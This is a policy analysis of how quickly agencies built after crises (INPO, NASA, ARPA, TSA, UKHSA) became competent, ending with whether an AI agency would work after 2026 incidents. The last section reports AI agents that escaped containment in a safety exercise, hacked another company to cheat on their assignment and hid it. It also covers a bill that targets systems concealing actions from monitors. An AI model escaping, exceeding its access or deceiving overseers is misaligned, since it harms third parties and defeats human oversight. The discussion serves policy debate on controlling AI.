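The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO's private pressure works best when a public regulator can close a plant. The NRC also depends on INPO. It uses operating data that INPO collects and accepts INPO accreditation as a way for utilities to meet NRC training rules.

The NRC is now reducing its own inspections, partly because the industry has done well. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others made or proposed since 2025, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

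Good plants may need fewer inspections. But if INPO's influence comes partly from the NRC, a weaker NRC could also weaken INPO, and the NRC would be less likely to notice. The Deepwater Horizon commission cited a voluntary programme from 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks, as an example of self-policing with too little regulatory backing. The SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008.

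### Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety

The chemical industry tried something similar after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on health, safety and the environment.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that they had used a sample of 1,500 companies and allowed for plant size and product type. Members had improved their pollution control, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). The study concludes that self-regulation is hard to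 maintain without explicit sanctions.

Responsible Care did not necessarily make its members worse. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection as one danger for such schemes, and here companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from a respectable label. Either way, the label was a bad guide to which companies were improving fastest.

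*Changing Business as Usual* is more favourable to Responsible Care, noting that the trade association could expel members and citing research that found executives putting pressure on companies that ignored the codes. King and Lenox have better evidence because they looked at what happened to pollution, but their study covers the programme's early years, when it did not require independent checks. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* says that members must now have outside audits, so the programme may work better today.

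Offshore oil companies formed the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute in 2011, after Deepwater Horizon. The commission that investigated the spill had recommended a body like INPO but insisted that it be separate from the Institute, which lobbies for the industry and had long opposed stricter safety rules.

The centre focuses on companies' safety management systems. The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits it with strengthening those systems and spreading good practice, but finds that it has fallen short in collecting the data needed to assess offshore safety. Without such data, the centre can hardly show executives how their companies compare with the rest, as INPO does for nuclear plants.

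INPO's model is harder to copy offshore because drilling involves many contractors, changing locations, and technology that companies want to hide from competitors. Michael Bromwich, who ran the drilling regulator after the blowout, warned that companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see confidential equipment. But the nuclear industry was also badly fragmented before 1979, so some of its later unity came from the accident and from INPO itself.

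### What made the nuclear case work

INPO's own list of reasons for its success includes the involvement of chief executives, its independence and confidentiality. It leaves out the NRC. The cases above suggest a somewhat different list:

- An accident at one company could have closed every company's plants.
- The members were few and had similar plants. In 2010, 26 utilities ran all 66 sites, so their chief executives could meet in one room.
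- In 1979 most utilities had local monopolies and could discuss their problems without helping a competitor. The sharing survived deregulation, so this may have mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going.
- INPO pays industry salaries and borrows industry staff, so its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.
- It grades each plant, and shows the grades to people who can replace the plant's managers.
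- An insurer can raise a bad plant's costs, and the NRC can shut it down.
- INPO does not lobby for nuclear power.

Responsible Care began with no independent inspections and almost no sanctions. The Center for Offshore Safety has a stronger regulator behind it, but it belongs to a lobbying organisation and lacks good data for comparing companies.

New reactor companies may soon also test the nuclear model. Membership of INPO is voluntary, and by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Of the other eight, one said it hoped to join, one said it was too early to commit fully, two indicated that they might join but made no commitment, and four gave no answer. Many of these companies have never run a reactor, and some plan small designs that INPO's methods may not suit.

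INPO is making the same argument to them that persuaded the utilities in 1979, that an accident anywhere would hurt them all. It also has some practical leverage. Place says in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that companies licensed under the NRC's two established sets of rules will have to meet its training requirements, for which INPO runs the accreditation process. But the Department of Energy authorises the pilot reactors, and in January INPO had not yet decided what part it would play in overseeing them.

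## NASA and ARPA after Sputnik

NASA opened a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and less than eleven years later it landed two people on the Moon. This makes it the obvious example for the view that a government can build a good agency in a hurry, though NASA started with thousands of experienced staff. The Defense Department had set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) even sooner. ARPA later paid for research that led to the internet, but it found this role, its best known, only after losing the space programme.

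### From Sputnik to the Space Act

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. The United States already had a satellite project, Vanguard, but the Eisenhower administration had given it low priority so that it would not interfere with military missiles. The administration had also chosen a design based on Navy rockets over a mainly Army proposal that would have made better use of existing work, according to Robert Rosholt's official history, put online by NASA (2023). On November 8, five days after the Soviets launched a second satellite with a dog on board, the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, told the Army to try to launch a satellite as well. Twelve weeks later, on January 31, 1958, the Army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1.

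The Army launched Explorer 1 before ARPA or NASA existed, so neither agency can take credit for it. The Army's speed in launching it also suggests that the United States had fallen behind partly because of its priorities, which a president can change much faster than the country can train engineers.

McElroy created ARPA on February 7 and temporarily put it in charge of the country's space projects. The White House took longer to decide which agency would run the civilian projects permanently. Senator Clinton Anderson had proposed a bill giving much of the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the administration opposed it and needed an alternative. On March 5 three advisers, including the president's science adviser, James Killian, recommended building a new agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research body founded in 1915. Eisenhower agreed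 the same day. He signed the Space Act on July 29, and NASA opened on October 1.

The advisers acknowledged that NACA had little experience managing large contracts, could not quickly stage the kind of launch that would restore American prestige, and had to follow rigid civil service rules on pay. The Space Act fixed some of this by letting NASA pay certain staff above the normal scale and keep unspent research money after the end of the year. NASA also modelled its purchasing rules on the Pentagon's, which its contractors already knew.

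### What NASA inherited

NASA's *65 Years Ago* reports that about 8,000 NACA employees went home on September 30 and came back the next morning as NASA employees, with their routines unchanged. They brought three large laboratories and a budget of about $100 million a year. Popular Science's *A 1958 Birthday Greeting to NASA from its First Administrator* reports that the new administrator, T. Keith Glennan, took the job only on condition that NACA's head, Hugh Dryden, become his deputy.

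It is less clear how much NACA knew about space. *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins* quotes the chairman of a NACA committee, who estimated in early 1958 that 55 percent of the agency's work already applied to space flight. That is probably too high. Other NACA figures for the main laboratories range from 29 to 40 percent, except for one division at 90 percent. NACA had a reason to exaggerate because it was competing for the space programme at the time, but even a third of its work was a considerable head start.

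The armed services supplied much of the rest. Half of the roughly $310 million NASA had to spend in its first nine months came from the Defense Department, along with projects the department was giving up. The Army handed over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California at the end of 1958 but kept Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama until July 1960, when the transfer brought NASA 5,367 people. By the end of that year, the old NACA laboratories and von Braun's centre employed 82 percent of NASA's staff, according to figures Kraemer gives in *Organizing for Exploration*.

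NASA absorbed its main parts over 21 months, whereas most of the agencies that formed the Department of Homeland Security joined it in a single month. The NASA merger still caused friction. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's managers had expected to decide what the country would explore, and they resented the smaller role that NASA gave them. Space work also began to crowd out aeronautics, NACA's original work, and in 1960 an outside committee recommended giving aeronautics a senior advocate at headquarters.

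NACA could not provide people who had run enormous projects, so NASA borrowed them from the military. At the start of 1963 it had about 180 officers on loan. The most important loan came soon afterwards, when Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile programme, joined NASA and became director of Apollo.

### Failures, a goal and a fire

NASA's first launches went badly. Its first three Moon probes, launched between October and December 1958, all failed to reach the Moon, although Pioneer 1 got about 70,000 miles from Earth and returned useful data on radiation. The Vanguard program, which moved to NASA when the agency opened, put only two satellites into orbit in the eight attempts after its first success. In July 1960 the first Mercury capsule to fly on an Atlas rocket was lost about a minute after launch. That November a Redstone rocket carrying another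 empty Mercury capsule rose a few inches and settled back on the pad.

Unreliable rockets probably explain these failures better than NASA's newness does. By the time Sputnik flew, eight of the eleven test flights of America's three large missiles, the Atlas, Thor and Jupiter, had failed. NASA used rockets from the same families, so even a perfectly organised agency would have lost some.

NASA also had ordinary administrative troubles. It could not set up a coherent financial management system in its first year because its finance staff were too busy with emergencies. The outside committee of 1960 reported "no crises, no serious deficiencies", but NASA's official history notes that the report had a reputation for blandness and suggests the committee may have wanted to spare Glennan. The committee's main concern was that headquarters and the laboratories had not settled who decided what. NASA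 reorganised its headquarters in late 1959, and reorganised again in 1961 and 1963.

The agency also lacked a firm goal. Its long-range plan put a Moon landing some time after 1970. On April 12, 1961, three and a half years after Sputnik, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Anyone assessing NASA that week would have concluded that it had not caught up with the Soviet Union.

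President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a contest the United States could win. Johnson's reply of April 28, which appears in the document collection *Exploring the Unknown*, identified a Moon landing, possibly in 1966 or 1967, as the first dramatic project in which the country could beat the Soviets. Kennedy announced the goal on May 25, with the end of the decade as the deadline. NASA then grew very quickly, as Kraemer's figures show:

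| Year | Budget | NASA employees | Contractors' employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About $0.5 billion | 10,200 | 36,500 |
| 1961 | $1.0 billion | 17,500 | 57,000 |
| 1963 | $3.7 billion | 29,900 | 218,400 |
| 1965 | $5.3 billion | 34,300 | 376,700 |

By 1965 there were eleven contractor employees for every NASA employee. A government review led by Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, had warned in 1962 that officials needed enough technical skill to supervise contractors' work, and that contractors were hiring away the people who had it. In late 1965 Phillips inspected North American Aviation, which was building the Apollo spacecraft, and found serious problems with its schedule and the quality of its work.

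On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at high pressure and contained material that burned easily, and the crew could not open the hatch quickly. Investigators blamed both NASA and North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft. NASA was more than eight years old, so its hurried founding can hardly have caused the fire, though the pressure to meet Kennedy's deadline probably contributed. The agency redesigned the spacecraft, resumed crewed flights in October 1968, and landed Apollo 11 on the Moon nine months later.

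### ARPA loses the space programme

McElroy wanted ARPA to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from running rival space programmes. For eight months ARPA supervised nearly all of the country's space projects, including civilian ones. Its budget for the following year was about half a billion dollars, more than NASA's.

ARPA soon lost most of its space projects. NASA took over the civilian ones when it opened. In September 1959 McElroy decided to return the military ones to the services, mostly to the Air Force. Van Atta writes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that about half of ARPA's staff left with the space work. By 1961 ARPA's budget had fallen to about $200 million.

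Whether this was a failure depends on what ARPA was for. NASA's official history says officials first regarded ARPA as a one-year agency. Herbert York, ARPA's chief scientist, later recalled that everyone there understood its space role to be temporary. Its director, Roy Johnson, a former General Electric executive, evidently hoped for more. He drew up long-range plans for military spaceflight, fought the transfers and left in November 1959.

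ARPA did some good as a stopgap. In August 1958 it ordered von Braun's team to build a very large rocket from a cluster of existing engines, which became the first of the Saturn rockets. York, who by then directed all Pentagon research, saw no military use for the rocket and cancelled it. He changed his mind after a technical review, then arranged to transfer it to NASA. But ARPA did not end the rivalry between the services. The Air Force resisted ARPA throughout, and the official history suggests that adding an operating agency to the three services may have confused matters further.

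Two of ARPA's original assignments lasted longer. It spent years on missile defence, which led to better radars but no effective shield. It also developed ways to detect nuclear explosions, including satellites that helped monitor the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. ARPA succeeded at this second job, which the president had given it in the years after Sputnik, but the work had little to do with catching up in space.

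### How ARPA found another role

York thought that losing the space programme left ARPA room for everything it did later, including the internet. He had helped to take the programme away, so he had reason to see the result as a benefit, but his explanation is plausible. An agency of about 70 professional staff could not have managed rockets on that scale and still had much time for computers.

In 1962 ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who thought people should be able to work directly with computers instead of submitting jobs and waiting for the results. His office paid university researchers to work on the idea. Its later managers built the ARPANET, a computer network that began operating in 1969 and became one of the foundations of the internet.

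The agency, which added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA, still works in a broadly similar way. Windham and Van Atta, in *DARPA*, describe about 100 programme managers, most of whom serve for three to five years. A typical programme works as follows:

1. A manager proposes a difficult technical goal and persuades the agency's leaders to pay for it.
2. The manager invites proposals and chooses the researchers, often backing several teams with different approaches.
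3. The programme spends tens of millions of dollars over three to five years.
4. If the technology works, DARPA tries to pass it to the armed services or to companies, because it has no laboratories of its own.

Short appointments bring in new ideas and make it harder for managers to protect old projects. DARPA also has no laboratories of its own, so it can drop a subject without finding other work for the scientists who studied it.

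Some of these features came out of the fight over ARPA's creation. The armed services disliked the new agency, so McElroy's office reassured them by agreeing to keep it small, use their contracting staff and not build separate laboratories. These concessions made it hard for ARPA to run a space programme but suited it well for exploratory research, although Moe would expect them to cripple an agency.

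ARPA's freedom to choose projects also led to some bad ones. Under Project AGILE, which supported the war in Vietnam, ARPA's deputy director William Godel ran what amounted to his own covert operation, and successive directors knew little about it. Windham and Van Atta call much of AGILE naive and poorly managed. They also describe the Future Combat System, an attempt by DARPA and the Army to use robots in ground warfare, which cost about $20 billion before the defense secretary cancelled it. The Army deserves much of the blame for rushing to buy the system, but DARPA helped start it.

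ARPA nearly disappeared before its most famous work produced results. In 1965 the deputy defense secretary, Cyrus Vance, came to favour abolishing it. If he had succeeded, historians would probably remember ARPA as a stopgap that lost the space programme in less than two years. It recovered in the 1970s partly by turning to stealth aircraft and precise conventional weapons. ARPA was a modest success as a response to Sputnik, but it did much better at research that hardly anyone had in mind when it was founded in February 1958.

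### Whether these cases show that haste can work

In his 2002 testimony, Light listed NASA among earlier reorganisations that responded to a perceived threat, along with the Defense Department in 1947 and the Energy Department in 1977. NASA is an encouraging precedent, but most of its advantages were unusual.

The most important factor in NASA's case was inherited competence. Congress needed only a few months to create NASA because NACA had spent 43 years building laboratories and training researchers, and the armed services had spent more than a decade on rockets. NASA opened 12 months after Sputnik, but nearly all the preparation had happened before the launch. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration had to build its workforce almost from nothing.

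Competent predecessors do not guarantee that a new agency will perform well, however, as FEMA's decline inside the Department of Homeland Security suggests. NASA kept its laboratories intact and gave them work close to what they already did, whereas the department broke up FEMA's functions.

Money helped NASA avoid some of the usual conflicts. Its budget rose roughly tenfold between 1960 and 1965, so it could start new projects without taking much from old ones. The White House, by contrast, promised that the Homeland Security merger would need no new money. But money doesn't fully explain NASA's success, because its laboratories already worked well when its budgets were much smaller. More money also could not have quickly given a new agency engineers who had not yet been trained.

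NASA also had an unusually clear measure of success, because anyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Frequent rocket failures were more useful to the engineers. They happened in public and within minutes, so NASA had many chances to find mistakes and could not easily hide them. An airport screening agency, by contrast, may never face a real bomber. Kennedy chose the Moon partly because the United States had already lost the races to launch a satellite and a person, and Johnson advised him that it had a good chance of winning this one.

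Finally, NASA had no industry to regulate. It spent 80 to 90 percent of its budget on outside contracts, so aerospace companies wanted it to grow, and Kraemer points out that spreading the money around the country gave members of Congress a stake in the programme. An oil regulator or an audit board imposes costs on companies, which then have reason to weaken it. NASA's main opponents were inside the government. The Army did not want to give up von Braun's team, but the president had the authority to order the transfer and did so in late 1959.

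## What the cases share, and what studies of many agencies show

ARPA opened four months after Sputnik, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened almost three years after Lehman Brothers failed. The table ranks ten agencies created after crises by how quickly they opened, counting from the triggering event (March 2020 for Covid-19). When an agency began operating competently is a matter of judgement, so the table gives the milestone used.

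| Agency and trigger | Kind of response | Months to law or order; to opening | Years to competent operation | Inherited capacity | Missions | Powers gained | Result and measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA (Sputnik) | New body | 4; 4 | 5 (computing research) | Little | 3 | Control of space projects, soon lost | Lost the space programme; strong later research |
| INPO (Three Mile Island) | Industry body | No law; 9 | 4 (assessments of whole plants) | Little; borrowed industry staff | 1 | Grades, but no legal powers | Automatic shutdowns fell from 6 a year per plant to none at most plants |
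| NASA (Sputnik) | Merger with new powers | 10; 12 | 4 (astronaut in orbit) | Large | 2 | Freer pay and spending rules | Moon landing in 1969 |
| TSA (September 11) | New body | 2; 14 | Not shown by 2017 | Almost none | 1 | Screening at commercial airports | Missed 67 of 70 covert tests in 2015 |
| Homeland Security (September 11) | Merger | 14; 18 | 12 (clean accounts) | Large but uneven | Many | Authority over 22 agencies | Still on GAO's High-Risk List |
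| Audit board (Enron) | New body with new powers | 8; 18 | 2 to 3 (full inspections) | None; hired auditors | 1 | Inspections, standards, fines | Share prices responded almost 20% more to earnings news |
| Drilling safety bureau (Deepwater Horizon) | Split | 1; 18 | 7 to 8 (new investigation procedures) | Nearly everything | 1 | Few from the split itself | Met GAO's criteria by 2021; effect on safety unclear |
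| UKHSA (Covid-19) | Merger and split | 13; 19 | At opening for science; 4 for accounts | Large | 1 | Few | Quick work on Omicron; two years without an audit opinion |
| Stability council (2008 crash) | New body | 22; 24 | 5 (first designations) | Members' own agencies | 1 | Designating firms | Four designations, all ended by 2018 |
| Consumer bureau (2008 crash) | New body with new powers | 22; 34 | 4 (first enforcement cases) | Moderate | 1 | Rules, inspections, lawsuits | $21 billion returned, by a supporter's count; crippled in 2025 |

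The column on competent operation is the weakest because its milestones are so different, such as a set of accounts for Homeland Security and an astronaut in orbit for NASA. NASA would look worse by Homeland Security's measure, since it could not set up a coherent financial system in its first year.

### Did haste cause the failures?

Haste does not seem to have caused the failures, since NASA and INPO opened sooner than any of the weak cases. The bank rescue fund of 2008, which the table omits because it was temporary, was signed into law in under three weeks and cost far less than people expected.

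This doesn't mean that speed helps, since NASA could open quickly only because it took over an existing agency. The time an agency took to open is also a poor measure of how hastily it was planned. Homeland Security took 18 months to open, but its planners had only about six weeks.

All ten agencies were also created fairly quickly, so the table can't show how one created more slowly would have performed. Public Health England came out of a planned reorganisation, and President Carter created FEMA through a merger that no disaster had prompted. Both disappointed when a catastrophe came. But they are a biased sample too, because agencies that did badly in a disaster get the most scrutiny.

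Haste damaged administration more consistently. The price of the TSA's recruitment contract rose sevenfold in nine months, and UKHSA opened without an audit committee. NASA also had financial trouble but still reached the Moon.

### Five other explanations

The competence these agencies inherited explains their performance better than the haste of their creation does. NASA and UKHSA took over working laboratories, while the TSA had to find 55,000 screeners. The audit board fits this explanation worst. No public body had inspected auditors before, yet the board was carrying out full inspections in its second year. But it could hire people who already understood auditing, and the TSA had no comparable supply of good screeners. Homeland Security inherited far more staff than any of the others, but management problems came with them.

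A single mission seems to have helped INPO and the audit board. The TSA is the clearest counterexample, since it also had a single mission and apparently carried it out badly. Having one mission removes a source of conflict, but it doesn't make an agency skilled at its work.

The audit board and the consumer bureau gained new powers, while the reforms that produced the drilling bureau and UKHSA mostly moved existing units. The stability council fits this distinction least well, because it gained a power that large firms feared but used it on only four of them.

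Fast feedback helped NASA, whose rocket failures were public and came within minutes of launch, and INPO, which could count reactor shutdowns. ARPA fits this explanation worst, because the value of its computer network took many years to become clear. The TSA also fits poorly, because it eventually had thousands of covert test results to learn from but was slow to fix the problems they revealed.

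Finally, the people an agency oversees may have reason to cooperate. Nuclear utilities feared one another's accidents, and aerospace companies wanted NASA to grow. The audit board is again the hardest case to explain, because the accounting profession had lobbied against the bill that created it. But the board's inspections were compulsory, so it depended less on goodwill.

A combination fits the cases better than any one of these. An agency seems to need a supply of trained people, and either willing partners or a power it can use to compel unwilling ones. NASA, INPO and the audit board had both. The TSA lacked the people, and the stability council was seldom able or willing to compel anyone. Homeland Security still doesn't fit well, because it had many experienced staff and formal authority over them.

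Ten cases are too few to make this more than a guess. Suppose each agency is judged a success or a failure, and a coin toss decides whether it has some irrelevant feature. That feature will match at least eight of the ten verdicts about 5 percent of the time. With five such features, the chance that at least one matches that well is about one in four.

The sample is also poor. Nine of the ten agencies are American, and all are well known, often because they did something spectacular or failed in public. Some of the verdicts could easily go the other way. ARPA failed if its job was to run the space programme, and nobody knows how much credit INPO deserves for safer reactors. If both count as failures, NASA is the only success among the three agencies set up fastest.

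### How long agencies survive

Studies of larger samples avoid some of these problems, but most measure survival rather than performance. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) traced 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. It reports that 62 percent had ended by 1997, although its count of 251 ended agencies is 59 percent of the total. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that were created and ended in between.

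Lewis estimated how various conditions changed an agency's yearly risk of termination:

- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67 percent.
- One party's control of both the White House and Congress roughly doubled it.
- Creation by statute, as opposed to an executive order, cut it by about half.

The last finding fits the drilling bureau, which one interior secretary created by order and another merged away in the same manner. The results as a whole cast doubt on Moe's view that an agency's first supporters can protect it for long. They are less of a problem for Higgs, who worries about government's powers, because the work usually outlives the agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a new board to carry out the remaining functions. Lewis counts an agency as terminated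 if it loses its name, location and some of its functions, even if its staff carry on elsewhere.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, asked when in its life an agency is most at risk. An older theory held that new agencies are the most vulnerable, because they have not yet built up support. Theories of protective design imply the opposite, since the coalition that created an agency is strongest at the start. Carpenter and Lewis propose a third pattern:

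1. Politicians don't know at first whether a new agency will be competent or loyal.
2. They learn mainly from rare and costly failures.
3. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until they have learned enough.
4. The risk of closure therefore starts low, rises, and then falls as the agencies that remain prove themselves.

They removed the temporary agencies and a few others from Lewis's data, leaving 398 agencies, 227 of which had ended. The risk of ending did rise and then fall, peaking at about five years. The exact peak is uncertain because the risk in the second year was statistically indistinguishable from the risk in the fifth.

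If a large merger needs at least five to seven years, as GAO estimates, politicians may be readiest to close an agency just as it starts to work well. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak created in 2023, lasted just over three years before Andy Burnham broke it up. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls it a rare example of a well-planned department and says it had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation.

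*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) comes closest to a direct test of haste. It studies 63 federal bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term and describes them as "hastily conceived". Only 16 still existed in 2007, among them the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Securities and Exchange Commission. About 54 percent had lasted no more than 12 years, compared with 49 percent in Lewis's data. With 63 bodies, a gap of five points could easily be chance. Eight of the bodies were also relief organisations for the Depression and lost their purpose when it ended, so some of the early deaths had nothing to do with poor design.

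Boin and colleagues also found that the same design could hurt an agency early and help it later. Being outside any larger department raised an agency's risk of closure for about the first five and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Agencies run by a board or commission showed a similar pattern. A legislator therefore can't easily choose a structure that will protect a new agency at every age.

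An agency's survival is a poor guide to its performance. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober 2020) describes the Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors. It was weak for years, improved under a new chairman, and lost its funding in 1979. Some observers at the time thought the contractors turned against it because it was becoming effective. The Commodity Exchange Authority, by contrast, drew heavy criticism for its regulation of futures markets, and Congress replaced it in 1974 with a stronger commission that took on its staff. Using federal employment records from 1974 to 2016, Libgober found that when Congress closed agencies over regulatory capture, their staff seldom lost jobs or pay. The threat of closure may therefore do little to improve staff performance.

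### Programme ratings

Comparisons of performance across many agencies are rare. One source is the White House ratings that Carrigan used in his work on regulators. These scored about 1,000 federal programmes from 0 to 100, with half the marks for results. The 75 programmes under independent commissions averaged 74, compared with 66 for the other 941. Commissions run fewer grant programmes, which tended to score badly. Allowing for programme type reduces the gap to a little under six points.

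Moe would expect agencies with this much protection from the president to do worse. The gap was widest for research programmes, where commissions averaged 90 and other agencies 73, but commissions ran only 11 of them. Greater independence made no clear difference among agencies not led by a commission, so shared leadership may matter more than freedom from the president.

The scores are open to dispute because the White House awarded them, and agencies with a conservative reputation tended to score higher. Congress also chooses which jobs to give to commissions and may give them the easier ones. The ratings do not separate agencies that Congress built in a hurry from the rest.

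### What reorganisations cost in Britain

The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted more than 90 British government reorganisations in just over four years and put the gross cost of the 51 largest at £780 million, or about £15 million each. Of that total, £230 million is the auditors' own estimate of costs for which the organisations had not supplied figures. The total leaves out most of the lost productivity and expertise, as well as any savings.

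Later estimates are similar. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new department at a minimum of £15 million, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, treats £34 million as the total, which would make the productivity loss £19 million. The largest changes cost far more. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost over £170 million, and the health department expects to spend £1 billion to £1.3 billion on redundancies as it absorbs NHS England, according to Dunton (2025), in *DHSC says health-reorganisation redundancy bill could hit £1.3bn*. The department expects the merger's 18,000 job cuts to save more than £1 billion a year by 2029.

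Abolishing public bodies is expensive too. *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO* (Johnstone, 2012) reports that closing 262 of them could cost £830 million, almost double the government's first estimate.

The distraction probably matters more than the £15 million, which is a small sum for an ordinary department. White and Dunleavy (2010) estimate in *Hasty changes to the machinery of government can disrupt departments* that the disruption can last up to two years.

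The benefits are harder to find. No department in the auditors' survey had set measures for what it hoped to gain, although about three-quarters of arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, had done so. One finance director told the National Audit Office that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were".

The same survey allows a rough comparison between hurried and planned changes. New departments usually started on the day the prime minister announced them, while arm's-length bodies had an average of 16 months to prepare. Reorganisation at first harmed morale and productivity in two-thirds of the departments. Among arm's-length bodies, it harmed morale in half and productivity in a quarter. These results are consistent with haste doing damage, but only six departments gave clear answers to some of the questions, and departments differ from arm's-length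 bodies in other ways.

A launch date can cause trouble even after two years of preparation, as it did for the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Three older commissions merged to form it in October 2007. They had just paid 185 employees £11 million to leave, and the new body had little say over who went. It opened 140 people short, with only 10 of its 25 directors in place. It then paid £300,000 to rehire seven of the departed staff as consultants, after they had received £600,000 in severance.

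Moving slowly also causes problems, because staff don't know where they will end up. Government Executive's *Report says communication hallmark of successful agency reorganizations* (2003) lists swift implementation and time to adjust among the things successful mergers need. This advice fits the British evidence if governments plan first and then move quickly.

The National Audit Office proposed a way to do this for departments. Ministers could change who reports to whom at once, while most staff stayed where they were. After two years, officials would review the arrangement and make permanent changes only if these still seemed worthwhile. UKHSA could have started in much the same way. An American president would find it harder, because a new department needs a statute, and Congress might have lost interest in passing one by the time of the review.

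## Whether an institution built after an AI warning would work

In July 2026, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic then warned that its models had broken out of tests and entered other organisations' systems. These incidents alarmed legislators without causing a catastrophe, so they count as warning shots. By early December they had led to several bills in Congress but no new agency.

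### Wait, build now or prepare

One view is that governments should wait, because only an incident creates the political will for a serious agency and shows what it should regulate. Hardly anyone recommends this openly, but it is roughly what Congress has done. President Trump seems to object to regulation at any time, since *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes him resisting calls for more oversight even after the summer's incidents. Some House Republicans complain instead that the government isn't enforcing the laws it already has, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

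People who want to build an institution now argue that it would take years to become competent. Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, calls for a fully staffed department before another breach frightens investors away from AI companies. Orynbayev, a deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan during the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the single "AI czar" that the White House was considering would be too weak. Tom Ridge's months as a White House coordinator without agencies of his own support that view. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), safety and consumer groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, though they didn't specify a new agency.

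A middle position is to prepare now for rapid expansion later by drafting laws and setting up a small expert body. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* comes close to this position when it raises the question of how to leave an emergency with robust solutions. A modest example is the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief legislators after incidents. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

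The disagreement depends mainly on whether a warning produces political will and useful lessons, and on how quickly a government could build competence afterwards. The bills of 2026 provide some evidence on the first point.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an emergency would go as follows:

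1. A company that learns of a covered incident has 15 days to report it. Covered incidents include a system hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.
2. The homeland security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and decides whether a covered incident has occurred.
3. If it has, the secretary can order a proportionate response, from suspending certain users to a full shutdown.
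4. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable and preserves the model and its records. CISA checks that it has obeyed, if necessary by inspecting the site.
5. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

A company could be fined $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. Only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million from a system, or about $1.4 million a day, would be covered, so even the lower fine would exceed the daily revenue the smallest of them get from it. These penalties are far heavier than the audit board's early fines.

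The bill's weak point is that it gives CISA no extra staff or money. The White House similarly promised that the Homeland Security merger would need no new funds. CISA is also a poor choice for an unfunded job at the moment. MeriTalk reported that Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said in May that the administration had "weakened CISA in the last year". The agency would have to write its main rules within 90 days, which leaves little time for public comment. In 2010, a court struck down one of the drilling regulator's notices because the regulator had skipped public comment.

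The bill might not cover the breach that made it topical. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion still applied.

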